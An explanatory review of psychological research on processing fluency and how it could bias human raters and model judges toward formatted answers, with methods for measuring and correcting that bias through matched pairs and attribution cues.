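# Reducing fluency and formatting bias in raters by pointing out its source

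## How ease of reading comes to influence judgments

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to read, recall or understand something; its opposite is disfluency. Psychologists have studied its effects since the 1970s because the feeling affects judgments it is irrelevant to. People tend to accept an easily read statement as true, to find an easily seen picture pretty, and to think they have met an easily read name before, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the print. When people rate written answers, one form of this problem is formatting bias, a preference for headings, bullets, bold text and similar markup beyond what they add to the quality being judged. Ease of reading is probably not its only cause, since a rater may also take neat markup as a sign of care.

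Human raters score answers or pick the better of two, and a model judge is a language model instructed to do the same. A reward model learns from many such preferences to score any answer, and developers use its scores to train another model. If raters prefer bullets, the result can therefore be a chatbot that puts everything in bullets. The psychology of fluency is about people, so although a model judge may well show a similar preference, we should not assume that a feeling of ease causes it.

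Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to descale a coffee machine. One version of the answer lists six steps as bullets under a bold heading, with the key words in bold. Another version gives the same six sentences in a plain paragraph. One step is wrong in both versions, because the user rinses the tank before adding the descaler and never afterwards. A rater judging only whether the instructions are correct should give both versions the same low mark.

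### Where the feeling comes from

*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) distinguishes two main kinds of fluency. Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing something, which depends on the contrast between print and background, the legibility of the font or handwriting, a speaker's accent, and how long the thing stays in view. Conceptual fluency is the ease of understanding what something means, which depends on how complex the message is, how well it fits its context, and what the reader already knows. Repetition increases both. Fluency can also come from ease of recall. *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder) gives the classic example, from Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in which people judge that more English words start with "r" than have it as their third letter. More words actually have "r" as their third letter,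 but words are easier to recall by their first.

Bullets and headings probably increase both kinds of fluency. White space and short lines make the text easier to read, and a reader can see at a glance that the descaling has six steps.

These sources all feel much alike, so people readily notice ease or difficulty but are poor at telling what produced it. Schwarz describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which people who read an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the exercises to be hard, while those who read it in a clear font were happy to try them.

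The standard demonstration that ease of reading affects judgments of truth is *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999). Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates statements in various colours on a white screen and asked whether each was true. The 32 statements all had the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red stood out clearly from the background, while green, yellow and light blue were only moderately visible. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance.

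The effect of visual ease on judgments of truth has not always replicated. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies that showed statements in high or low colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which confirmed that the manipulation worked, but did not judge them truer. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought. These findings suggest that visual ease can shift judgments of truth but does not always do so, and that a suspicion of formatting bias in a rating process is a reason to measure it in the raters involved.

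### Feelings as evidence

The usual explanation for why ease affects judgments is the theory of feelings-as-information, which Schwarz and Gerald Clore first developed for moods in 1983. On this theory, people use a current feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging, unless they think the feeling has another cause. Someone in a bad mood rates unrelated things lower, but the effect goes away once the person decides the rain caused the mood. Psychologists call this decision about causes attribution, whether or not the person reflects on it. Misattribution is choosing the wrong cause, and discounting is giving a feeling less weight because another cause explains it.

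People give a feeling more weight the more relevant it seems to the task, and less weight when they have other evidence and the motivation and capacity to consider it. A rater who has never descaled a coffee machine and is at the end of a long shift has little besides the feeling to go on when judging advice about descaling. If people find recall easy despite music they believe is distracting, they give the ease more weight than they otherwise would. They treat the feeling like any other piece of evidence, so an instruction could change how much weight they give it.

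### Experience, attribution, interpretation

Unkelbach and Greifeneder break the process into three steps. A person must experience the ease, attribute it to something relevant to the judgment, and interpret it as a sign of the quality being judged, such as truth, merit or familiarity. If any step fails, the ease has either no effect on the judgment or a different one. Someone who wants scores to reflect content can therefore intervene at any step.

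Experience comes first, and it depends on contrast with something else. People do not notice how easily they recognise their own family at breakfast; they would notice a stranger at the table. In the same way ease registers when it departs from a baseline, from what the person expected, or from whatever came just before. Dechêne and colleagues tested this in 2009, in experiments that Unkelbach and Greifeneder report. People who judged a list that mixed repeated and new statements rated the repeated ones as truer. People who judged only repeated or only new statements showed no such difference. Liking for Japanese characters followed the same pattern. A rater who sees the bulleted descaling answer next to the plain one is in the position of the people with the mixed list, so pairwise comparison may well be the setting in which layout matters most. The obvious remedy is to show every answer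 in one format, so that there is no difference in ease for the rater to notice. (It removes only the ease that comes from layout, of course. A long, winding sentence stays hard to read in any format.)

People attribute the ease of reading to whichever possible cause stands out. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think that people usually find the right one. This is harder with the descaling answer, because the bullets and the instructions appear together and the rater has no particular reason to think about the bullets. The rater then attributes the ease to the explanation itself and concludes that whoever wrote it must know about coffee machines. The remedy is to point out that the ease comes from the layout. Experimenters have eliminated fluency effects in this way, for instance by telling participants that the feeling came from background music or a poor font.

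A rater can know that the ease comes from reading the answer and still mistake it for a sign of correctness. People can interpret the same ease differently depending on the question they are asked. Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt showed people pairs of grey shapes, one of which they had seen before. They asked some people which shape they liked better, others which was brighter, and others which was darker. All three groups tended to pick the shape they had seen before. Similarly, a rater asked whether the descaling answer is correct may take ease as a sign of truth, while a rater asked whether it is well written would be at least partly justified in relying on ease.

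People learn what a feeling of ease means from feedback or from a theory about it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) gave participants a learning phase in which the easily read statements were mostly false, and told them after each answer whether they had been right. In the test that followed, they judged the easily read statements false. Winkielman and Schwarz gave people a theory instead. They asked people to recall either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard, and told half of them that happy memories fade quickly. Those people rated their childhood as less happy when recall had been easy. Those who heard that unhappy memories fade showed the opposite pattern. A rating team can give raters feedback on answers with known errors, or explain that tidy layout is no evidence of correctness. The answers used for feedback need to be balanced, because if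 most of the bulleted ones are wrong, raters will learn to distrust bullets, which is another bias.

### A cue that is often right

Raters should not ignore how an answer reads. Unkelbach and Greifeneder base their account on the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judge what they cannot observe from cues that they can. For example, people use school grades as an imperfect guide to intelligence, which they cannot observe directly. A cue's validity is how strongly it is related to the property being judged. A judgment is biased when the weight the judge gives a cue does not match the cue's validity.

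Fluency is often some evidence of accuracy. Consistent material is easier to process than material that contradicts itself, and a claim is easier to process when it fits what the reader already knows. Claims the reader has heard from several independent people are also easier to process, and they are more likely to be true. If the descaling answer had said to empty the tank and then run the descaler from the full tank, a careful reader would have stumbled, and that difficulty would have been good evidence against the answer. A rater trained to disregard every feeling of ease or difficulty loses that evidence.

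People make errors when they base a judgment on ease that comes from an irrelevant source, and they are not good at telling relevant sources from irrelevant ones. Schwarz reports a study in which participants watched a group discussion and estimated how many people shared an opinion voiced in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57 per cent, and those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72 per cent, a reasonable increase. But those who heard one speaker voice it three times estimated 67 per cent. In another experiment, Song and Schwarz warned people that some questions would have no correct answer, then asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Of those who read the question in an easy font, 88 per cent failed to notice that it should have said Noah, compared with 52 per cent of those who read it in a difficult font. A rater reading a cleanly formatted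 list may likewise miss an incorrect item.

Layout can also justify a higher score. Someone descaling the machine is better off with a list than a paragraph, so a rater may reasonably score the bulleted version higher for usefulness, but not for correctness.

### From repetition to formatting

Much of what psychologists know about correcting fluency effects comes from experiments on repetition. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. In an exposure phase, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. In a test phase, which may come minutes or months later, they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the difference between the ratings of repeated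 and new statements. Across 182 studies, Ye and colleagues found it to be small but robust.

It is less certain that fluency causes the repetition-induced truth effect. Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge a statement by the concepts in memory to which its words refer and the links between them. In their account, reading a statement strengthens those links, so when people read it again, it fits better with what is in memory and seems truer. One of their findings is hard to reconcile with a simple fluency account. People who had read that "Othello" was Verdi's last opera responded faster to the statement that "Falstaff" was, a sign of greater ease, but they were less inclined to believe it because the two statements contradict each other.

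The accounts do not exclude each other. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, reply that response times mix the ease of seeing with the ease of understanding, and that fitting a statement to existing knowledge is what conceptual fluency means. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, say more cautiously that what researchers have measured as fluency in these studies may also contain familiarity, recognition or coherence. The dispute matters in practice for formatting because a bullet in front of a sentence adds no link in memory between the things it mentions, such as descaler and rinsing. To the extent that repetition works through such links, layout has no equivalent effect, and a correction that succeeds against repetition may act on something that formatting does not involve.

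Vogel and colleagues also directly compared the two sources of ease, repeated content and visual contrast. They had 264 online participants read statements and later judge a mix of new statements and paraphrases of the old ones. Half of the statements they judged appeared in high contrast to the background and half in low. Some participants rated truth on a six-point scale, and others rated how pretty the statement looked. Repeated content raised truth ratings from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised them only from 4.26 to 4.36. High contrast raised prettiness ratings from 3.44 to 4.44, while repetition had no reliable effect on them. In a second experiment, 102 people learned which judgment to make only after the statement had left the screen. The results were similar, except that repetition also had a slight effect on prettiness.

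If layout affects ratings the way contrast does, it should change a score for correctness a little and a score for appearance a lot. Many rating forms include neither, only a single mark for overall quality, which appearance can influence unnoticed. The comparison is rough, since the low-contrast statements were nearly illegible and a plain paragraph is not. Headings and bullets also help readers follow the content, which colour does not.

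A lesson about one source of ease does not always carry over to another. In Unkelbach's experiments, people who had learned from colour contrast that ease meant falsehood went on to judge repeated statements false. But when Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) varied contrast and repetition together in the test, the lesson learned from contrast did not extend to repetition. Other evidence can also override the effect of presentation entirely. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants who knew whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson relied on that alone. Adding pictures, which should have made the statements easier to process, had no effect on their judgments of truth. Raters with a reliable source beside the answer may be less influenced by the answer's layout than people guessing about obscure cities.

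The timing also differs. In a repetition study, the ease builds up during the exposure phase, when an experimenter can warn people or set them a different task well before they are asked what is true. The rater of the descaling answer has no earlier phase. They read the bullets, experience the ease and give a score within a minute or two, so a correction has to reach them before they start reading or take effect while they read.

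## Measuring the bias before and after a correction

A team that wants to correct formatting bias first has to decide what its ratings should measure. The two descaling answers should tie on correctness, but the bulleted one deserves some advantage on usefulness, so raters judging usefulness would be wrong to ignore the bullets.

It is harder to say how large that advantage should be. The team could give each version to a few dozen people with a coffee machine and count how many skip a step. Most answers won't be tested this way, so the team will need a rule, for instance that layout may decide between two answers of equal substance but may never make up for a factual error. It also helps to ask raters about correctness and usefulness separately, because this shows which of the two ratings the bullets have raised. The example below is about correctness, where the target is no preference between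 the versions.

### Matched pairs and the bias score

A matched pair is two versions of one answer with the same content and different formatting. To make one, the team can strip the markup from a formatted answer or add markup to a plain one. It should do some of each, since a list turned into a paragraph often reads badly, and a paragraph split into bullets can lose the words that joined its sentences. If a heading contains an instruction, such as "Rinse the tank again afterwards", the plain version must contain it too. Someone who will not be rating the pairs should read both versions and discard any pair whose content differs.

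Raters then choose the better version in each pair or call a tie. The team should randomise which version comes first, because if the bulleted version always did, a rater who favours the first answer would appear to favour bullets. With a model judge, the team can easily present every pair in both orders and record a tie whenever the judge's choice changes with the order.

The bias score is the share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one:

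b = P(prefers formatted) − P(prefers plain)

It runs from −1 to 1, and ties count towards the total. Its standard error follows from treating each pair as a number: 1 if the rater chooses the formatted version, −1 for the plain version and 0 for a tie. The bias score is the average of these numbers. Their squares are 1 for every choice and 0 for every tie, so the average square is p₊ + p₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the two shares. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which for n pairs gives

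SE = √((p₊ + p₋ − b²)/n)

In an invented example, raters compare 200 matched pairs. They choose the formatted version 128 times and the plain version 52 times, and call the other 20 pairs ties. The bias score is 0.64 − 0.26 = 0.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The team then introduces a correction and tests it on a fresh sample of 200 pairs. The counts are now 104, 76 and 20, so the bias score is 0.14, with a standard error of 0.07.

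The bias dropped by 0.24. Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the drop is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 0.09. The 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from about 0.06 to 0.42. The correction probably reduced the bias, but the true drop could be anywhere from slight to larger than the original bias. The interval for the remaining bias runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, so some bias probably remains.

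Two hundred pairs is a small sample for this purpose. If a correction really lowers the bias by 0.24, a test of this size will produce an interval that excludes zero only about three times in four. To halve the width of the interval, the team would need about 800 pairs in each sample.

The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, which is rarely quite true. If ten raters judge twenty pairs each, one rater who strongly prefers bullets contributes twenty similar choices, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A better estimate comes from drawing whole raters at random, with replacement, recalculating the drop many times and measuring how much it varies. A bias score for each rater is also useful, because an overall score of zero can come from raters who are indifferent to layout or from a group in which half still favour bullets and the other half now disfavour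 them.

A before-and-after comparison is also weak because other things change between the tests. Raters gain practice, and the team may revise its guidelines. If there are enough raters, the team can avoid this problem by giving the correction to a random half of them, testing both halves in the same week, and comparing the results with the same arithmetic.

### Pairs that differ in quality

A rater who chooses at random has a bias score of about zero, and so does one who thinks every answer is worthless and calls every pair a tie. On matched pairs, both get about the same score as a rater who has learned to ignore bullet points, so the team needs a second set of pairs in which one answer is better.

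For the coffee machine, one answer could tell the user to rinse the tank after descaling and the other leave that step out. Both should have the same layout, with bullets in half the pairs and plain paragraphs in the other half. The quality score is the share of choices for the better answer minus the share for the worse one, and its standard error has the same formula. If raters choose the better answer 150 times in 200 before the correction and the worse one 30 times, with 20 ties, the quality score is 0.60.

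The correction cut the bias score from 0.38 to 0.14, about 37 per cent of its earlier value. The score would fall by the same amount if raters kept their old habits on 37 per cent of the pairs and guessed on the rest, but the quality score would then shrink in the same proportion, from 0.60 to about 0.22. If the quality score is 0.56 instead, the raters can still tell a good answer from a bad one, and guessing does not explain the drop in bias.

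Comparing pairs of answers may not reveal that a rater has become sceptical of everything, because such a rater may still pick the better answer. To detect this, the team should also ask raters to judge single answers that it knows to be right or wrong. Plain answers are the most informative, since raters who have only stopped giving credit for bullets have no reason to mark plain text down. Suppose raters used to accept 80 per cent of the correct plain answers and 40 per cent of the faulty ones, and after the correction they accept 60 and 20 per cent. The gap is still 40 points, so they tell correct answers from faulty ones about as well as before, but they now reject twice as many correct answers.

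The team may also want some pairs in which the faulty answer has bullets and the correct one is a plain paragraph. It can then count how often raters choose the faulty answer because of its layout, which is probably the figure that matters most to whoever uses the ratings. The team can use pairs with bullets on the correct answer to detect overcorrection, because raters who have come to distrust bullets will sometimes choose the faulty paragraph.

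The team should mix all these pairs in random order among ordinary work. A rater who sees the same text both with and without bullets will soon guess the purpose and may take more care than usual. The team can avoid this by showing each rater only one version of each answer, chosen at random, and comparing the average marks for the two layouts. This needs more ratings, because marks also vary with the answer and the rater's severity.

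### Why raters should see both formats

If every answer in a session has bullets, ease of reading may hardly affect the marks, and the team could conclude that it has no bias to correct. The evidence for this comes from experiments by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007), reported in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*. They showed people statements in high or low colour contrast and varied whether the contrast matched that of the preceding statements. People rated high-contrast statements as truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had changed.

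Repetition follows the same pattern. Its effects on belief and liking disappeared in *Mix me a list* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2009) when the test included no new items. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for photos, which are perhaps closer to formatting because they decorate a claim without supporting it. For example, a photo of a bowl of macadamia nuts is no evidence that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Photos made claims seem truer when each person judged some claims with photos and some without, but not when separate groups saw only one kind.

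Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people also have a reason to rely on a change in ease, because it often means that something around them is different. One of their own experiments used the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind rather than by how many do. Participants did four tasks that became steadily harder or steadily easier. They then had to list either two arguments about internet voting, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. People normally end up more favourable after listing two arguments in favour than after listing eight. Here they did so only when listing the arguments was easier or harder than the first four tasks had led them to expect.

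Participants in that experiment reported about the same ease whether or not they had expected it. The earlier tasks had apparently changed how much they relied on the feeling, but not how strong it was. A team therefore cannot detect formatting bias by asking raters how easy each answer was to read, because raters might give the same reply whether or not the ease influenced their choices.

Contrast between items can also lower the mark given to the harder one. Wänke and Hansen cite a meta-analysis of 51 repetition studies in which the gap between repeated and new statements at the test was larger than the amount ratings rose when people judged the same statements again. They infer that the new statements had lost credibility beside the repeated ones. A bias score of 0.38 may likewise combine a bonus for bullets with a penalty for plain text. To separate the two, the team can have another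 group of raters mark only plain answers and compare the averages.

The evidence that contrast between items matters is mixed. Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate the result of Hansen and colleagues in two online studies, varying how many statements in a row had the same colour contrast. Sudden switches in contrast had no effect on judgments of truth. For repetition, the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues includes a comparison from a revised draft. The average effect was 0.38 standard deviations when each participant judged both repeated and new statements, and 0.17 when separate groups judged them. But this comparison is weak evidence either way, because only 5 of the 366 effects came from separate groups and the interval for their average runs from −0.28 to 0.61.

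None of these experiments used bullets or headings, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to formatted answers. Mixing formats is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and makes the team less likely to miss a real bias. The mix should resemble the raters' normal work, since a test with bullets in half the answers may give a different score from a queue with bullets in nearly all of them. It should also stay the same before and after the correction. Otherwise, a drop in measured bias may come from a more uniform set of answers rather than from the correction.

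### Interpreting the results

A negative bias score means that raters now prefer the plain version. If the score's whole interval lies below zero, they have overcorrected. A team that reports only the size of the drop can miss this overcorrection, since a change from 0.38 to −0.20 looks like a larger success than a change from 0.38 to 0.14.

A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objected to the draft's claim that labels marking statements as false during the exposure phase had reduced the illusory truth effect. The effect was 0.43 without labels and −0.18 with them, with an interval from −0.33 to −0.03. The reviewer said the effect had reversed, because people now judged repeated statements less true than new ones. People who remembered the labels may have had good reason to do this, but raters who mark down the bulleted half of a matched pair do not, because both halves have the same content.

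A team should also be slow to conclude that a correction has had no effect. With 50 pairs in each sample instead of 200, the same drop of 0.24 would have an interval from about −0.11 to 0.59, so the correction could have done nothing or removed the bias completely. "Unchanged" in the table below therefore means that the interval is narrow enough to rule out any change the team would care about. The table is for judgments of correctness. For judgments of usefulness, the team should replace zero with the advantage it has decided layout deserves.

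| Bias score after the correction | Quality score | Verdicts on plain answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No effect |
| Closer to zero | Unchanged or higher | Unchanged, or more favourable to correct answers | Discounting |
| Closer to zero | Unchanged or lower | Harsher on correct and faulty answers alike | General scepticism |
| Closer to zero | Lower | Correct and faulty answers fare more alike | Guessing, or less attention to content |
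| Clearly below zero | Any | Any | Overcorrection |

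## Telling raters where the ease comes from

The simplest way to correct formatting bias is to tell raters that the bullets made the answer easy to read. According to feelings-as-information theory, a rater who attributes the ease to the layout should stop treating it as evidence that the descaling steps are right. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, mostly with moods, ease of recall and familiar faces. Very little of the evidence concerns text layout, and the best-known experiment provides weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

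### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, set out to separate how much people recall from how easy recalling it feels. (Later authors cite the paper as 1991, the year it appeared in a journal.) The two usually go together, since someone who has often been assertive can easily recall many examples. To separate them, Schwarz and colleagues asked some people for so many examples that the task became hard.

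In the first experiment, 40 women at a German university described situations in which they had behaved assertively or unassertively. Half described six situations and half described twelve. In pretests, most people had easily produced eight or nine but struggled to get past ten. The women then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales. Those who had described six assertive situations averaged 6.3, and those who had described twelve averaged 5.2. The second group rated themselves lower despite having listed twice as many examples, presumably because finding them had been hard. Unassertive situations had the opposite effect, with averages of 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. The pattern narrowly missed significance (p < .07).

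A second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, though the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale. People who had to list twelve examples might have rated themselves lower because they ran out of good examples and ended with weak ones, rather than because the task felt difficult. To check this, two judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the participants. The final examples in the lists of twelve were at least as clear-cut as those in the lists of six.

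This experiment included a first attempt to get students to attribute the feeling of ease or difficulty to the task. Some students heard that most earlier participants had found the task easy, and others that most had found it difficult. Someone who struggles with a task that everyone finds hard ought to blame the task. But the information did not significantly change the ratings. Schwarz and colleagues suggested that people judge their assertiveness by their own standards. A student who easily remembers being timid may be bothered by it even if everyone else remembers such things just as easily.

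### Blaming the music

The third experiment gave participants a more specific cause for how easy recall felt. Seventy-eight women did the same recall task while listening to meditation music through headphones. Some were told that the music makes it easier to recall times when they had behaved assertively, and others were told that it helps with recalling times when they had felt insecure.

If the music supposedly helps a woman recall the kind of memories she is looking for, it explains why six come easily. It can't explain why twelve are hard to find, and that difficulty should worry her more because she struggled even with help. If the music supposedly helps with the opposite kind of memory, it explains why twelve are hard to find but not why six come easily.

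To keep the women aware of the music, the experimenters had them listen to it for 30 seconds and rate it before they began. The experimenters also told them in a note that it would play for the whole task, because people notice the difficulty only after they have written down several examples. The table gives the average self-ratings on a nine-point scale, where higher means more assertive.

| Situations recalled | Heard that the music helps assertive memories | Heard that the music helps insecure memories |
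|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.0 | 4.4 |

When the music could not explain how recall felt, women who recalled assertive situations rated themselves at 5.6 after six examples and 4.5 after twelve, as in the earlier experiments. When the music could explain it, they rated themselves at 3.9 after six and 4.8 after twelve. They had apparently stopped relying on the feeling and gone back to judging by the number of examples. Women who recalled unassertive situations showed the same switch. Their ratings rose from 3.1 after six examples to 4.4 after twelve when the music could not explain the feeling, and fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when it could.

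These averages come from groups of nine or ten women, so they are very imprecise. For example, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between 5.6 and 4.5 runs from about −0.3 to 2.5. Schwarz and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. None of the four differences between six and twelve examples would be significant on the usual two-tailed tests. The women asked for twelve examples also did not report significantly more difficulty than those asked for six, so the two tasks may not have felt different.

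The strongest result in the experiment is a three-way interaction, F(1, 70) = 9.75, which means that the effect of recalling more examples depended on whether the music could explain the feeling. In every row of the table, the women who heard that the music helps assertive memories rated themselves lower. Their ratings, in the left-hand column, add up to 15.5, and those in the right-hand column add up to 19.9. Because of how the design combines the story about the music with the type and number of examples, the interaction tests this same gap of 4.4.

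Attribution predicts the difference in each row. For instance, a woman who easily recalls six assertive situations should give that ease less weight if she attributes it to the music. But the same difference could arise without any feeling of ease. A woman who hears that the music brings back assertive moments may expect to feel bold, notice that she doesn't, and rate herself as less assertive. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

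### Other sources, other judgments

In *The availability heuristic revisited*, Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995) used the same approach with 28 students who estimated how frequent something was. The estimates were lowest when the students believed an irrelevant feature of the situation had helped them recall examples, and highest when they believed it had hindered them. Similarly, if a rater thinks of bullets as choppy and distracting, the ease of reading a bulleted answer may seem more impressive, so the team has to tell raters that the layout makes the answer easier to read.

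An experiment with 142 undergraduates at the University of Michigan tested a plainer statement about the task. The students recalled either four or twelve events from their childhood, then said whether there were large parts of it they could not remember. Of those who recalled four events, 19 per cent said yes, compared with 46 per cent of those who recalled twelve, although the second group had just remembered three times as many events. When the experimenters first mentioned to another group recalling twelve events that most people find this difficult, only 27 per cent said yes. When they said that most people find it easy, 44 per cent did.

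The drop from 46 to 27 per cent fits the attribution explanation, but the two groups had only 28 and 26 members, and the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from about −6 to 45 percentage points. The statement was also much like the one that had failed in the second assertiveness experiment. People may care more about how others fare when judging their own memory than when judging their own assertiveness, or the difference may be due to chance. In either case, telling raters that the layout caused the ease seems safer than telling them that most people find such answers easy to read.

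Two experiments used a source more like formatting. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) includes in its meta-analysis an experiment in which Ruder and Bless blamed the difficulty of the task on an oddly shaped writing space. The experiment by Greifeneder and colleagues (2010) was closest to real rating. Readers gave essays in legible handwriting better marks than the same essays in poor handwriting, but the difference went away when the experimenters discredited legibility as a cue. Legibility, like layout, is a property of the page and has no bearing on whether the content is right. A rater also sees it while reading the answer, whereas the women in the music experiment had to explain how it felt to search their memory. Unlike neat handwriting, though, bullets deserve some credit when raters are judging usefulness.

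### Asking about the source

People tend to like things they have seen before. Bornstein and D'Agostino suggested that this happens because familiar things are easier to perceive, and people mistake that ease for liking. On their account, people who know they have seen something before discount the ease, so their liking increases less.

Weisbuch and Mackie (2009), in *False fame, perceptual clarity, or persuasion?*, asked whether people would also discount the ease if they had already attributed it to something else. Their participants, all women, saw a series of faces. For some, the series included four 23-millisecond flashes of another woman's photo, too brief to notice. Some participants then rated how sharply focused that photo was. Finally, everyone read a short essay in favour of raising taxes to repair freeways, with the photo beside it.

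In the first experiment, with 55 participants, the flashes made the photo look clearer. Women exposed to the flashes rated its focus at 3.87 on a seven-point scale, against 3.12 for the others. Among those who did not rate the focus, the flashes raised the rated strength of the essay's arguments from 2.36 to 3.33, though the difference was only marginally significant. Among those who did rate the focus, the arguments' rated strength was slightly lower after the flashes, at 2.38 against 2.88. Apparently, participants who attributed the ease to a sharp photo did not also attribute it to the arguments.

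The second experiment, with 70 participants, compared the question about focus with one about how much they liked the woman. Without any question, the flashes raised agreement with the essay from 2.36 to 3.77. When participants rated their liking first, the flashes still raised it, from 2.75 to 4.11. After the question about focus, participants exposed to the photo agreed no more than the others, with averages of 3.75 and 4.46. Weisbuch and Mackie concluded that a question removes the feeling's influence only if it concerns something that could plausibly explain the feeling. A photo's focus is a more plausible reason for it being easy to see than how much someone likes the person in it.

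If the question about focus worked by leading women to attribute the ease to its source, agreement should have fallen among those who had been exposed to the photo, but it barely changed (3.75 compared with 3.77). The gap closed because agreement rose from 2.36 to 4.46 among the women who had never seen the photo, which attribution doesn't explain. With about twelve women in each group, this pattern may be due to chance. The first experiment fits the attribution explanation better, since the exposed women's ratings of the arguments did fall, from 3.33 to 2.38.

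In a third experiment, forty women answered no question before the essay. Afterward they rated how much they agreed with it and then how famous the woman in the photo was. The flashes raised both ratings, but among participants who had been exposed to the photo, those who thought her more famous agreed with her less (r = −.48). In the other group the two ratings were unrelated. Participants seem to have attributed the ease either to her fame or to her message, but not to both.

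A rating form could use this by having raters judge how easy the layout made the answer to read before they judge whether the answer is correct. A rater who has already credited the bullets for the clarity may be less inclined to credit the descaling instructions for it too. Raters would also have to answer the question, whereas they could skip a written reminder.

### What has to be in place

People need a believable source for the ease before they will discount it. A photo's focus worked as a source, but liking its subject did not. Layout should be more believable than meditation music was, because headings and bullets do make many answers easier to read. Nobody has to deceive the raters, and they can check the claim by comparing a matched pair.

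Raters must also be thinking of the source when they make the judgment. This is why the women in the music experiment rated the music first, and why Weisbuch and Mackie put their question just before the essay. Raters read a training manual's paragraph about bullets much earlier. When they reach the descaling answer, forty answers into a shift, they may no longer be thinking of the bullets as a source of ease.

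If time passes between the exposure and the judgment, people also have to remember the source. In 1989 Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of non-famous names, and a day later some of those names seemed famous. The names still felt familiar, but the readers no longer remembered why. Weisbuch and Mackie summarise the work on false fame as showing that familiar names were more likely than new ones to seem famous, unless people consciously recalled encountering them before.

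Judgments of truth are open to the same problem. Begg and colleagues (1992) paired statements with sources that participants knew to be unreliable, so anyone who remembered the source had a good reason to reject the statement. Participants still later rated these statements truer than new ones unless the source was especially memorable.

Raters usually see an answer's bullets while scoring it, so forgetting them is less of a danger than it was for Jacoby's readers. The danger is real when people judge from memory. A rater who compares the current answer with one from an hour ago may remember that the earlier answer was clear but not that it was a bulleted list. The risk is greater for a reviewer who picks the week's best answers from memory. It helps to collect scores while the answers are on the screen, and to show both answers again for any comparison.

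### How solid the evidence is

Weingarten and Hutchinson collected 582 effects from 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples and then made a judgment. They expressed each effect as a correlation, positive if people judged by ease and negative if they judged by the number of examples. Most of the effects (454) concerned judgments about the same thing people had recalled. These averaged .25 in the conditions meant to reproduce the original result. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, lowered the average to between .16 and .19 with the two methods Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred.

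In 22 of the 454 effects, the experimenters had offered participants another source for the feeling. Those effects averaged −.25, compared with .14 for the other 432. So the attribution reversed the effect of ease, as the music had seemed to do, rather than just removing it.

A rating team should expect a successful attribution to bring its bias score to zero, but not to reverse it in this way. Someone who stops judging by ease in a recall experiment can still go by the number of examples, and twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six. The two versions of the descaling answer contain the same steps, so a rater who discounts the ease has no reason left to favour either.

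Some of the studies had also asked people how easy the task felt, and Weingarten and Hutchinson used these answers to split the effect into a part that was mediated by reported ease and a part that was not. In the standard conditions, the two parts were about equal, at .11 each. In the conditions designed to weaken or reverse the effect, through attribution or other means, the part mediated by ease was .04 and the other part was −.21. The manipulations seem to have worked mainly by giving people something else to rely on, so naming the source may not be enough by itself. A rater who knows nothing about coffee machines has little else to rely on, and may end up guessing or going back to the feeling.

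The larger problem is that the basic effect of recalling few or many examples may hardly exist. A typical study in the meta-analysis had about 25 people in each group, which gives it a 45 per cent chance of detecting an effect of average size. Weingarten and Hutchinson calculate that a study needs about 58 per group for an 80 per cent chance. Two much larger studies have since repeated the assertiveness experiment, one by Yeager and colleagues (2019) with 1,325 participants and one by Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) with 661. Neither found a significant effect. Groncki and colleagues also ran three eyewitness studies with 312 to 350 people in each. Ease of recall did not affect witnesses' confidence in having identified the right person, although the longer task did feel harder in three of the paper's four studies.

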